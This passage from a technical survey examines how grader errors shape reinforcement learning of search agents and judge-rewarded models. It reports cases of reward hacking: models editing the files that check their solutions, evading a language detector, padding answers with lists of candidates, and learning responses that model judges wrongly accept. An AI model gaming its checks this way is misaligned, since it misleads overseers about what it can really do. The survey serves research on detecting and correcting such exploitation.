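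A model can learn a behaviour in earlier training that a grading error later rewards. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the files that checked the solutions. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B went from almost no cheating to a peak of 80% to 90% of rollouts, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same training.

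Some systematic grading errors don't spread during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang in which incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training score by about eight points, but the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems barely changed. Randomness in the grader can also help prevent exploitation. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept wrong responses containing "python" only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the word. A model judge that wrongly accepts a pattern only some of the time may therefore be safer than one that always does, though policies have also learned to exploit actual model judges.

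### When the grader rejects right answers

A policy can often avoid false negatives by changing its style. Egashira and colleagues had the grader reject right answers that used a common way of marking formulas. The models stopped using it, and their final scores were within half a point of those they reached when trained with an accurate grader. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both models still learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

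Containment should have a milder effect of this kind. If most reference dates look like "20 June 1837", a policy that writes "June 20, 1837" can get more reward by switching to the reference order. It would then write dates in fewer ways without losing any knowledge of them.

A missing alias is harder to work around because it affects one question rather than a general habit. If the reference list has only "Mumbai" and the policy always writes "Bombay", containment rejects all eight rollouts and the policy learns nothing from the question. Real graders' errors do cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on rollouts for the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

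False negatives do the most damage on hard questions, where few rollouts are right, even if the errors are random. Suppose a grader rejects 30% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If six of the eight rollouts are right, it rejects all six less than 0.1% of the time. If only one is right, it rejects that one 30% of the time, leaving the model no accepted answer to learn from. If two are right and it rejects one, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, but the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as a wrong answer.

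False negatives may also be more common on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A policy trained with such a grader would get most of its signal from questions it could already answer. The overall effect on the policy can still be modest. In a study by Xu and colleagues that the survey also covers, a policy trained with a rule-based mathematics grader scored 51.8%, and repairing the grader's false negatives raised its score to 54.5%.

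## Training runs that compared different rewards

Several research groups have each trained a search agent more than once, changing only the reward for its final answer. Token F1 (F1) beat exact match in two studies and lost to it in a third. Part of this conflict may come from the score each reward assigns when the agent gives no answer.

### Exact match, containment and F1 on one agent

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to search Wikipedia, using about 8,100 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A short first stage rewarded the model only for searching and for following the required format. In the second stage, they compared three answer rewards. Exact match and containment each gave +1 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one, while the F1 reward was the F1 score itself, between 0 and 1. A reply in the wrong format lost 2 points.

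They tested the three trained agents on both datasets and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions not used in training. Each cell below gives the exact-match and containment scores as percentages, with the gap between them in brackets.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0, 62.0 (7.0) | 29.0, 29.0 (0.0) | 24.8, 28.0 (3.2) | 39.7 |
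| Containment | 53.4, 65.0 (11.6) | 51.8, 59.2 (7.4) | 46.4, 54.4 (8.0) | 59.5 |
| F1 | 58.0, 65.4 (7.4) | 55.4, 63.6 (8.2) | 45.6, 52.8 (7.2) | 60.6 |

F1 training beat containment training by only 1.1 points on average. Containment training did better on Bamboogle, but only by two questions when scored by containment and one when scored by exact match.

The agent trained on exact match was far behind on two of the three datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0%, below the 34.8% that GPT-4o-mini reached by containment without retrieval. On HotpotQA, however, its exact-match score was higher than that of the agent trained on containment. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, but strictness alone doesn't explain the result well, because the reward was just as strict on HotpotQA, where training worked.

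The agent's answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA were also nearly all either fully right or fully wrong. Containment accepted no more of them than exact match did, and their average F1 was 30.0%, one point above the exact-match score. This training run may have gone wrong by producing an agent that answered "no" to most questions or often gave no answer, which would lead to scores like these. This is a guess, because Song and colleagues don't describe the answers.

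The gaps in brackets show how many answers contained the reference along with other words. On HotpotQA, the gap was 11.6 points after containment training and 7.4 after F1 training, so about 18% and 11% of the answers that containment accepted had extra words. This would fit with containment having taught the agent to pad its answers. But the gap didn't widen on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it was 7.4 points after containment training and 8.2 after F1 training.

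These gaps are modest for a reward that, according to Song and colleagues, often led to long answers full of irrelevant material. More than half the HotpotQA answers still matched the reference exactly. The format rules probably explain this, because they allow only a short final answer in the answer field. Song and colleagues tightened the rules step by step after seeing problems that included the padded answers. If the containment run in the table used the final rules, it shows the effect of containment when format rules already limit answer length. Without that limit, the padding could have been much worse.

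The comparison also has no scores from a model judge for the exact-match and containment agents, so it doesn't show whether the extra words were harmless phrases or second guesses at the answer.

### Rewards that ignore length

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, compared rewards that don't limit length so firmly. They trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and took 16 rollouts per question. Half of the total reward depended on the format and half on the answer. They tried three answer rewards:

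- token recall
- token recall with a penalty for long answers
- a verdict of 0 or 1 from Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model acting as judge

The agent trained on token recall added a lot of irrelevant text to its answers. The length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the agent then listed several candidates within the length it could use for free. The formula shows why this paid. With S for the length of the response and R for the length of the reference, the reward was

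token recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(S / 8R), 0), 4)

The penalty is zero until the response is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is "Edward Hopper", the agent can write 16 words, or eight two-word names, without a penalty. Doubling the list to 32 words brings a penalty of 0.2, so the extra names increase the expected reward only if they raise expected recall by more than 0.2. The penalty is capped at 0.8, so an answer of several hundred words that includes "Edward Hopper" still gets 0.2, while a short wrong answer that shares no words with the reference gets zero.

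The judge's prompt gives a list as an example of an incorrect answer. The agent trained with this judge beat the recall-trained agent by 34.71 points and the agent with the length penalty by 19.48.

A 72B Qwen judge also measured those gains, so essentially the same grader supplied the winning agent's rewards and scored its test. Any habit that the judge wrongly rewarded in training would have raised the test score too. The exact size of the gains is therefore much less certain than the direction of the result, which is still convincing because the padding shows up in the length of the answers, and length can be measured without a judge.

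For their main comparison with other systems, Wu, Guan and colleagues returned to token recall, which their own experiment had shown an agent could inflate. Their best 7B agent averaged 71.0% on six datasets, against 67.7% for an agent trained with the earlier method Search-R1. Recall alone can't rule out that longer answers account for part of the 3.3-point lead.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, describe similar padding under a reward that they call exact match. They trained search agents with a language model in place of the search engine, which avoids paying for real searches. In preliminary experiments, the agents often wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one.

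Strict exact match can't reward this behaviour, because a single extra word makes a response fail. Sun and colleagues use that strict rule in their evaluation, so the preliminary reward was probably containment, or "cover exact match". This is an inference, since Sun and colleagues give neither a formula nor scores for that reward, but it fits Song and colleagues' comparison, in which exact match produced the shortest responses. If the inference is right, the ZeroSearch experience is evidence against containment and has no bearing on exact match.

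Sun and colleagues switched to F1, which reduces the incentive to list candidates but doesn't remove it. Suppose all the candidates are as long as the reference and share no words with each other. A list of n candidates that includes the right one then has an F1 of

2 / (n + 1)

A single right answer earns 1, and a pair that includes it earns 2/3. If an agent gives Hopper a 50% chance of being right and Rockwell a 30% chance, naming Hopper alone has an expected reward of 0.50, and naming both has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward whenever it is more than half as likely to be right as the first. Exact match and strict correctness both give the pair 0, so an agent trained on exact match has a reason to name only one candidate.

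### Where exact match beat F1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* that exact match was the better reward. They used the Search-R1 method to train the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards and compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. They tested each agent on seven datasets, and the table gives the average scores in per cent.

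| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The agents trained with the exact-match reward scored higher than those trained with the plain F1 reward, even when scored by F1. The difference was clear for the 7B model but very small for the 3B model, at 0.9 points by exact match and 0.2 by F1. During the first 250 training steps, answers under the F1 reward were about 18% longer on average, which is consistent with that reward putting less pressure on agents to be brief.

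The main problem, more than longer answers, was that the agent stopped giving final answers at certain points in F1 training. This made the overall score drop sharply, though the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this behavior *answer avoidance* and attribute it to missing and wrong answers both earning a reward of zero.

To discourage this avoidance, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched. The penalties ended the avoidance and raised the 7B agent's score from 39.1% to 42.9%, just above that of the agent trained with exact match. They report exact match only without the penalties, so the table doesn't show whether F1 would still have scored higher if both rewards had included them. They also introduced both penalties at once, so it's unclear how much each one contributed.

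Their explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero reward for both a wrong answer and a missing one. Under F1, an agent with any chance of sharing a word with the reference gets more reward on average by answering, since the score can't be negative. Equal rewards for wrong and missing answers explain why the agent has little incentive to start answering again once it has stopped, but they don't explain why it stopped.

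Avoidance also appeared under exact match when Xu and colleagues used a different prompt. The prompt in the table's runs lets the agent search and answer directly. The other prompt, which is closer to the original Search-R1 prompt, required the agent to write out its reasoning each time it received new information. Late in training with that prompt, one agent found a date for the first Curious George book and kept repeating it in its reasoning without submitting it as an answer. Switching to the direct prompt raised the exact-match agent's score from 40.3% to 42.2%, a larger gain than the 0.7-point difference between exact match and F1 with penalties.

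The earlier comparison by Song and colleagues penalized a missing answer much more heavily. Their format rules require a final answer in the answer field, and an agent that breaks them loses 2 points from whatever its answer earns. An agent trained on F1 would therefore get −2 for leaving the answer out and at least 0 for attempting one. This difference could explain why F1 did well in their experiment and badly in the plain version of Xu and colleagues' experiment.

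The same rules also make it harder to compare Song and colleagues' own rewards. A right answer scored 2 points more than a wrong one under exact match and containment, but at most 1 point more under F1. The format penalty was 2 points, so format mattered at least twice as much relative to correctness in the F1 run. Some of that run's advantage could come from the stronger pressure to answer in the required format.

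The training algorithm affects the comparison too. Xu and colleagues also trained exact-match agents with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and used it for their final system, which combines it with the penalised F1 reward. For the 3B model, penalised F1 led exact match by 2.4 points with PPO and by only 0.3 with REINFORCE. For the 7B model, its lead was 0.7 points with PPO and 1.7 with REINFORCE. (The last figure weights the seven datasets equally. The paper's own average for the exact-match REINFORCE agent, 0.437, gives equal weight to the single-hop and multi-hop groups instead.)

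### Three runs per reward on a small model

Song and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both report one result for each reward, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) repeated each run with three random seeds, which set the order of the data and the randomness in the rollouts. A full pass through the training data cost roughly $120 to $140 in rented computing, even though the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is about a ninth the size of the 7B models. Such costs may be one reason repeated runs are uncommon.

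They trained with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of difficult multi-hop questions, with five rollouts per question. The three rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1. With the floor, a properly formatted rollout scored 0.1 even if its answer shared no words with the reference. They tested the agents on 51,713 questions from seven datasets. The untrained model averaged 9.2% on these by exact match. The table shows each run's best average exact-match score, in per cent, within the first 180 training steps.

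| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

Exact match came last for all three seeds, even though the test was scored by exact match. If the rewards were equally good, one particular reward would come last all three times with a probability of about 3.7%, and the same reward, whichever it was, would do so with a probability of 11%. Jayadas and colleagues prefer the first figure because they had set out to test exact match, but they acknowledge that they hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose.

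They also chose each run's best saved version using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates all the scores and could favour some rewards over others. They judge only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match for seed 44 to be clearly larger than this effect. That gap narrowed when they trained the seed-44 agents for longer. By about step 310, the exact-match agent's score had risen from 24.9% to 31.8%, slightly above the floored F1 agent's and 3.4 points below the plain F1 agent's. The agent may therefore just have learned more slowly from exact match.

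Slower learning would follow from how GRPO works. At the start of training, only about 4.5% to 4.8% of the agents' answers matched the reference exactly. If every question were equally hard, about 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match, and the agent would learn nothing about the answer from them. F1 can still give the rollouts in such a group different scores if some share words with the reference. With groups of 16, the share without an exact match would fall to about 47%, so a larger group might help as much as a different reward. Jayadas and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. They also didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, which would have been the most direct evidence for this explanation.

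On the multi-hop test questions, the agents trained on exact match ended 22.8% of rollouts without completing an answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among completed rollouts, all three groups did best with two searches, where accuracy was 38.6% for exact match, 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with a floor. This comparison may slightly favor the exact-match agents, because they finished fewer rollouts and may have left out harder questions. But it suggests that exact match taught the agents to give good answers without teaching them to finish reliably.

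Xu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their F1 agents stopped answering, while their exact-match agents were more stable under the same prompt. In both experiments, however, agents answered more often when a missing answer earned 0.1 less than a wrong answer with no matching words, rather than the same reward. Xu and colleagues created this difference with a penalty for not answering, and Jayadas and colleagues created it with the floor. Making a missing answer earn less than a wrong one may matter more than the choice between exact match and F1.

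The floor can make an agent answer more often without making it right much more often. For seed 42, it raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2% but exact match by only 0.9 points. The floor also makes training scores misleading. For seed 44, the floored F1 agent had the highest peak reward of the three during training, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%, because it received 0.1 for many wrong answers.

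Under the same reward, the best and worst seeds in the table differ by 3.0 to 5.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much chance matters. Larger models may vary less, but variation of that size could account for Song and colleagues' 1.1-point difference between F1 and containment, and for the 3.1- and 0.7-point differences that Xu and colleagues found for the 7B model. It couldn't account for the 20.9-point deficit of Song and colleagues' exact-match run. That deficit could still be an accident if the run failed for some reason other than its reward, and only repeating the run would settle this.

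### Judge rewards against string rewards

F1 also gives misleading scores to some answers that a model judge should grade correctly. If the reference is "20 June 1837", the wrong answer "21 June 1837" gets an F1 of 0.67 because two of its three words match, while a correct alias such as "Bombay" for "Mumbai" gets 0.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, tested whether replacing an F1 reward with a language model's verdicts improves training. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the live web and read pages over up to ten steps. They first trained it with GRPO and the F1 reward on questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They then switched to verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, changing nothing else. They ran each experiment three times.

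The test had 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, and each agent attempted every question four times. As graded by Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, the agents trained with the judge did much better than those trained with F1. The experiment is stronger than a single-run comparison because a chance difference is less likely to persist across three runs.

Wan and colleagues report an average of 61.4% for the original agent and 71.1% for their best one. Only part of this 9.7-point improvement is due to the judge, because the best agent also had a different training algorithm, cleaner training questions and a chance to recover from errors such as badly formed search requests.

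The two Gemini graders agreed on 97.62% of verdicts. This supports using the cheaper model as a stand-in for the larger one, but it also means that the test was hardly independent of the reward. If both graders wrongly accept the same kind of answer, an agent could learn to produce it and score well on the test. Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test grader's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement. That makes widespread errors unlikely, but 100 verdicts are too few to measure an error rate of one or two percent. A third Gemini model had also removed questions it judged faulty from seven of the benchmarks, so the test relied on Gemini models to select questions as well as to grade answers.

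Wan and colleagues also tried GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reward and saw no clear difference in performance. This makes the result more credible. The agent trained with GPT-5-Nano had no direct opportunity to learn the quirks of Gemini models, yet it did about as well when a Gemini model graded it. Both judges could still share a weakness, such as accepting lists of candidate answers, so this doesn't fully replace having people compare the agents' answers.

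Training on the test measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it. Exact-match training gave the lowest exact-match scores in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Jayadas and colleagues. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, F1 training gave lower F1 scores than exact-match training. A close match between reward and test may therefore inflate the advantage of the judge-trained agents, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The same reasoning applies to the Qwen judge in *MASKSEARCH*, though the size of the gain is more doubtful there because the reward and the test used essentially the same model.

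A string reward can also produce an agent that scores well with a model judge. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to answer questions about pictures by searching the web. The main reward was exact match, reduced when the agent had searched, to discourage unnecessary searches. A model judge then graded the test answers. The trained agent scored higher than the same model with a fixed search procedure (51.6% on average). It did about as well as a 32B model with that procedure (55.1%), while making over 30% fewer searches. The agent can't have gained simply by learning the judge's mistakes, because its reward came from a different kind of grader.

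The training questions were well suited to exact match. Wu, Deng and colleagues looked for questions with short, unambiguous answers. They also had a trained model attempt each question eight times and dropped it if every attempt failed. This removes questions that are too hard, but it would also tend to remove those with a wrong reference answer or a missing alias, because exact match would keep rejecting right answers to them. Exact match may work much less well on questions without this filtering.

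## What happens when the judge is the reward

A judge's error rates apply to the answers that researchers measured them on. When the judge supplies the reward, training shifts the model's answers towards whatever the judge accepts. So a judge that agreed with people on 90% of a model's answers before training might agree with them less often afterwards. The most direct way to find out is to have people grade answers from both the original and the trained model.

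### An audit before and after training

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning helps models recall facts they already know. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B to answer factual questions without searching or writing out their reasoning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

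The same judge graded the test, so the evaluation was circular, as in *MASKSEARCH*. Measured by this judge, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for the Qwen model and from 30.2% to 46.4% for the Llama model.

To check whether the judge was still reliable, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The sample was split evenly between the Qwen and Llama models, and between Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Human graders, the training judge and five models not used in training graded the answers. The human graders accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones.

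| Judge | Agreement with people, before → after | Right answers rejected, before → after | Answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (gave the rewards) | 89% → 95% | 11 → 5 | 45 → 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% → 93% | 13 → 7 | 43 → 57 |
| GPT-5 | 91% → 91% | 9 → 9 | 47 → 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% → 95% | 6 → 5 | 50 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% → 83% | 15 → 17 | 41 → 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 96% | 5 → 4 | 51 → 60 |

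None of the judges accepted an answer that people had rejected, either before or after training. Yang and colleagues also argue that if the policies had learned to exploit Qwen2.5-72B, its agreement with people would have fallen. The absence of false positives is stronger evidence against exploitation, because agreement can stay level or even rise if false negatives fall as new false positives appear.

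But people rejected only 36 of the post-training answers. Although the judge accepted none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, and ignoring false negatives, the Qwen model's 34.1% on Natural Questions would be nearly six points too high. More than half of its 12.7-point gain would remain, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

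### A judge can overstate progress without accepting wrong answers

The judge that gave the rewards accepted 14 more answers after training, while people accepted only eight more. The difference comes from false negatives:

change in accepted answers = change in right answers + change in false positives − change in false negatives

14 = 8 + 0 − (−6)

The judge rejected six fewer right answers after training, which raised the policy's score as much as six newly correct answers would have. The policy may have learned to phrase its answers in ways the judge is more likely to accept. This is fairly harmless, since the answers are right and a clearer answer is usually more useful. But someone who read the judge's score as a measure of recall would have thought the improvement in this sample was nearly twice as large as it was.

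The effect doesn't seem specific to the judge that gave the rewards, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also accepted 14 more answers. The other four judges accepted six to nine more, close to the human figure. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the counts are small. The training judge's false negatives fell from 11 of 56 right answers to five of 64.

Yang and colleagues suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. That fits the rise in agreement for four judges, but GPT-5's agreement didn't change and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell slightly.

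### Why short answers favour the judge

The prompt in this experiment asked for a single entity, stated as concisely as possible, which left little room for extra candidates or false claims. The judge's prompt, adapted from SimpleQA, also listed an added name and a repeated answer as examples of incorrect responses.

The reference answer also makes exploitation harder. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one phrase could earn a reward on every question because the researchers had built that error into the grader. A judge that compares names should accept "Edward Hopper" only when that is the reference answer. To earn rewards for wrong answers across many questions, a policy would need to find a flaw that makes the judge ignore the reference or misread it the same way each time.

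The test results give some evidence that the policies didn't find such a flaw. A response that the judge accepted regardless of the question should have raised scores on SimpleQA, where the models got only about 4% to 5% of the questions right. But training on SimpleQA changed those scores by less than one point in either direction, and training on the other datasets didn't help much either.

Yang and colleagues also sampled up to 256 answers per question from each model and counted the questions with at least one accepted answer. The trained models were well ahead with only a few attempts, but the gap was much narrower at 256. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. If the trained models had learned to fool the judge on questions they couldn't answer, they should have kept a large lead.

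False positives could do more harm on hard questions, where few answers are right. In one set of runs, Yang and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. Suppose a policy is right on 0.5% of its attempts at such questions and the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers. About two-thirds of the rewarded answers would then be wrong. An audit of this size would probably miss a 1% error rate.

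Those runs nevertheless achieved 83% of the gain from training on the full data. False positives may have been rarer than in this example, or spread over so many different wrong answers that the policy didn't learn to repeat any of them. Short answers help in the second case, because a wrong name accepted on one question is unlikely to earn a reward on the next.

### Which outputs an audit covers

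*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces much longer and more varied outputs. The agent, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, searches a library of 50,011 simulated tools, plans which ones to call and then writes an answer. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is the judge during training.

Yue and colleagues also multiply the planning reward by the answer score, so that an agent can't earn it with a tidy plan that fails. Without this link, the agent's success rate on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, fell from 49.7% to 40.6%. But if the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the agent also earns a reward for the plan behind it.

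Another part of the reward limits the damage by measuring how many of the reference tools the agent found and successfully used, which a program can count without the judge. Yue and colleagues still list their reliance on model judges as a limitation.

One way to check a judge like this is to compare its verdicts with human labels on *gold trajectories*, which are reference examples of a task done properly. This can test whether the judge applies the grading criteria correctly, but it barely tests for false positives if nearly all the examples are good. In a sample where 95% of the trajectories deserve to pass, a judge that accepts everything matches the human labels 95% of the time.

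Gold trajectories also can't contain habits that the policy picks up later in training, so high agreement on them would be weaker evidence about the reward than the 95% agreement Yang and colleagues measured on answers from trained models. Testing whether a judge still works after training requires a sample that includes the trained policy's failures as well as its successes.

### When one model checks another

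Comparing two judges is much cheaper than hiring people. The 97.62% agreement that Wan and colleagues found between Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, their training judge, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, their stronger evaluation judge, corresponds to 1,148 of 1,176 verdicts. They examined the other 28 by hand:

| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Training judge wrongly accepted the answer | 4 |
| Training judge wrongly rejected the answer | 11 |
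| Evaluation judge wrongly rejected the answer | 13 |

The training judge was wrong in 15 of these cases and the evaluation judge in 13, so neither was clearly better where they differed.

The comparison doesn't show how often either judge is right, because it counts shared errors as agreement. One judge was wrong in 15 of the 28 cases where they disagreed and the other in 13, but both may also have been wrong where they agreed. If both had wrongly accepted the same 50 other answers, their agreement rate would still be 97.62%. Wan and colleagues' manual check of 100 verdicts makes errors on that scale less likely, though they don't report an agreement rate for it.

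Shared errors are more likely when both judges come from the same family, because their developer probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. Wan and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5-Nano as the reward, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. People make grading mistakes too, but the policy has had no chance to learn from theirs, so human labels are stronger evidence, even if two people would agree less often than the two Gemini models did.

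### Agreement before training can be misleading

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement before training predicts how well it will perform as a reward. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and others gave the score directly.

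The judges rated the general quality of a response from 0 to 9, without a reference answer. The study is therefore about preference and doesn't test whether judges can recognise a correct answer. It also has no human labels, so "agreement" means agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

Liu and colleagues used the judges as rewards to train three small models for up to 1,200 steps. They then scored the trained policies with gpt-oss-120b. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

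| Judge used as the reward | Agreement before training | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.72 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.99 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.34 | High |

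The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, while the judge with the lowest agreement produced policies that scored well. This difference didn't show in the training rewards, because nearly all the policies earned almost the maximum reward from their own judge. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

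The high scores from gpt-oss-120b were also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that policies had learned to write responses that judges wrongly accept, including judges not used in training. A stronger judge, or one from another company, is therefore a useful check but can't replace having people read the outputs.

The length of training also matters. Under the reasoning judges, the policies' scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. Wan and colleagues stopped at 320 steps, and Yang and colleagues' settings imply about 625 steps for their larger datasets. Step counts aren't directly comparable across experiments with different tasks and batch sizes, but an audit at the end of a short run can't establish that the judge would remain reliable in a longer one.

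### Telling the current outputs apart

A judge can also become less useful as the policy improves. *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching, points out that the outputs a judge can't tell apart are "exactly the ones RL must learn to separate". Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing when the judge gives every attempt full marks.

The *CogEvol* judge rated pages for scientific correctness on a five-point scale. Pages from a 4B model averaged 4.20. Those from a stronger 27B model averaged 4.88, and 91% of them got full marks. The judge's scores therefore gave less signal for improving the stronger model, and the same could happen as a policy improves during training.

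The CogEvol team rewrote the judge's prompts to describe what each score meant. The stronger model's average fell to 3.54, and only 3% of its pages got full marks. Across 128 pages, the rank correlation between the judges' overall quality ratings and a human rater's rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't have improved that correlation.

A judge may also lack the information it needs to tell good outputs from bad ones. The original reward for interactive pages was based on screenshots, which couldn't show whether a game worked. The team added a program that operates the page's controls and gives no reward if they don't respond. When measured by this stricter reward, a 27B model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 out of 100 on games, while one trained with the same recipe on the new reward scored 57.6. The quality of the games dropped by only 9.7 points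 when measured by the old reward, but by about 36 when measured by the new one.

Matching human marks closely isn't always the best aim for a reward. The new checks gave zero to 18 of the 128 pages, but the human rater gave 13 of those some credit for the parts that looked finished. Adding the checks lowered the linear correlation with human ratings from 0.715 to 0.675, although the rank correlation rose slightly. The CogEvol team accepted the lower linear correlation because partial credit for pages that don't work would train the policy to make more of them.

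Their main benchmark is also circular, since it uses the new reward to score pages. There, the model trained with the new reward scored 63.7 on interactive pages, against 59.6 for the model trained with the old one. On EE-Eval, an external test with 127 computer-science topics, it scored slightly lower (57.5 against 58.0), though more of its pages ran without errors (123 against 116). EE-Eval mainly compares a page's structure with an ideal version, so it may miss some of what the new reward improved. Still, its results are stronger evidence that the pages were more reliable than that they were better overall.

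### Is a judge with a reference answer safe enough?

The preference study probably overstates the danger for short factual answers. A policy can influence a judge in many ways when the judge has to assess a response without a reference, but a judge with a reference mostly has to decide whether two names or dates match. The audit by Yang and colleagues suggests that capable judges rarely accept answers that don't match, even after training.

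The counterargument is that a low average error rate isn't enough, because training can make a rare error common. An early audit could easily miss such an error, but an audit of the same size would probably find it once the policy had learned to exploit it. This is a good reason to repeat audits during training.

How serious this is depends largely on how much text the judge reads. The policy has few ways to mislead a judge that sees only a short final answer, and the available evidence supports using such a judge as a reward. It has far more ways when the judge reads a full report, especially with a high-recall prompt that accepts the right answer anywhere in the text. The audit covers only short answers, so it can't justify the same confidence in judging full reports.

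## How to check a grader and correct its scores

A developer who wants a judge to grade long reports needs human labels for those reports. About 200 labels can reveal large errors and correct an average score, but are much less useful for ruling out rare errors.

### Collecting the human labels

The first step is to write down what counts as a correct answer before anyone looks at the grader's verdicts. The guideline should settle the cases that cause the most disagreement, such as partial names, approximate dates and lists of candidate answers. Two people can try it on 20 or 30 answers, revise it and then leave those answers out of the check.

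Anyone who adjusts the judge's prompt also needs to test it on answers that weren't used to make the adjustment. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that people who build judges rarely keep tuning data separate from test data. It also helps to set a pass mark before testing, as Tran did for the judge that fell short of it.

A random sample may contain very few of the grader's errors. In the legal study by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly accepted about nine answers in 1,000, so a random sample of 100 would probably include at most one such error. It is better to sample the accepted answers, which contain all the false positives, separately from the rejected answers, which contain all the false negatives. Both samples should include extra answers that are long or hedged, because these give judges more chances to make mistakes.

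The counts from such a sample need weights because rejected answers make up too much of it. For every 1,000 legal answers, the judge accepted 621, of which nine were wrong, and rejected 379, of which 108 were right. A sample of 100 from each group would include about 99 right answers that the judge accepted and 28 that it rejected, which gives a false-negative rate of 28 / 127, or 22%. Scaling each group back to its full size gives 108 / 720, or 15%. If long or hedged answers are oversampled, their counts need the same adjustment.

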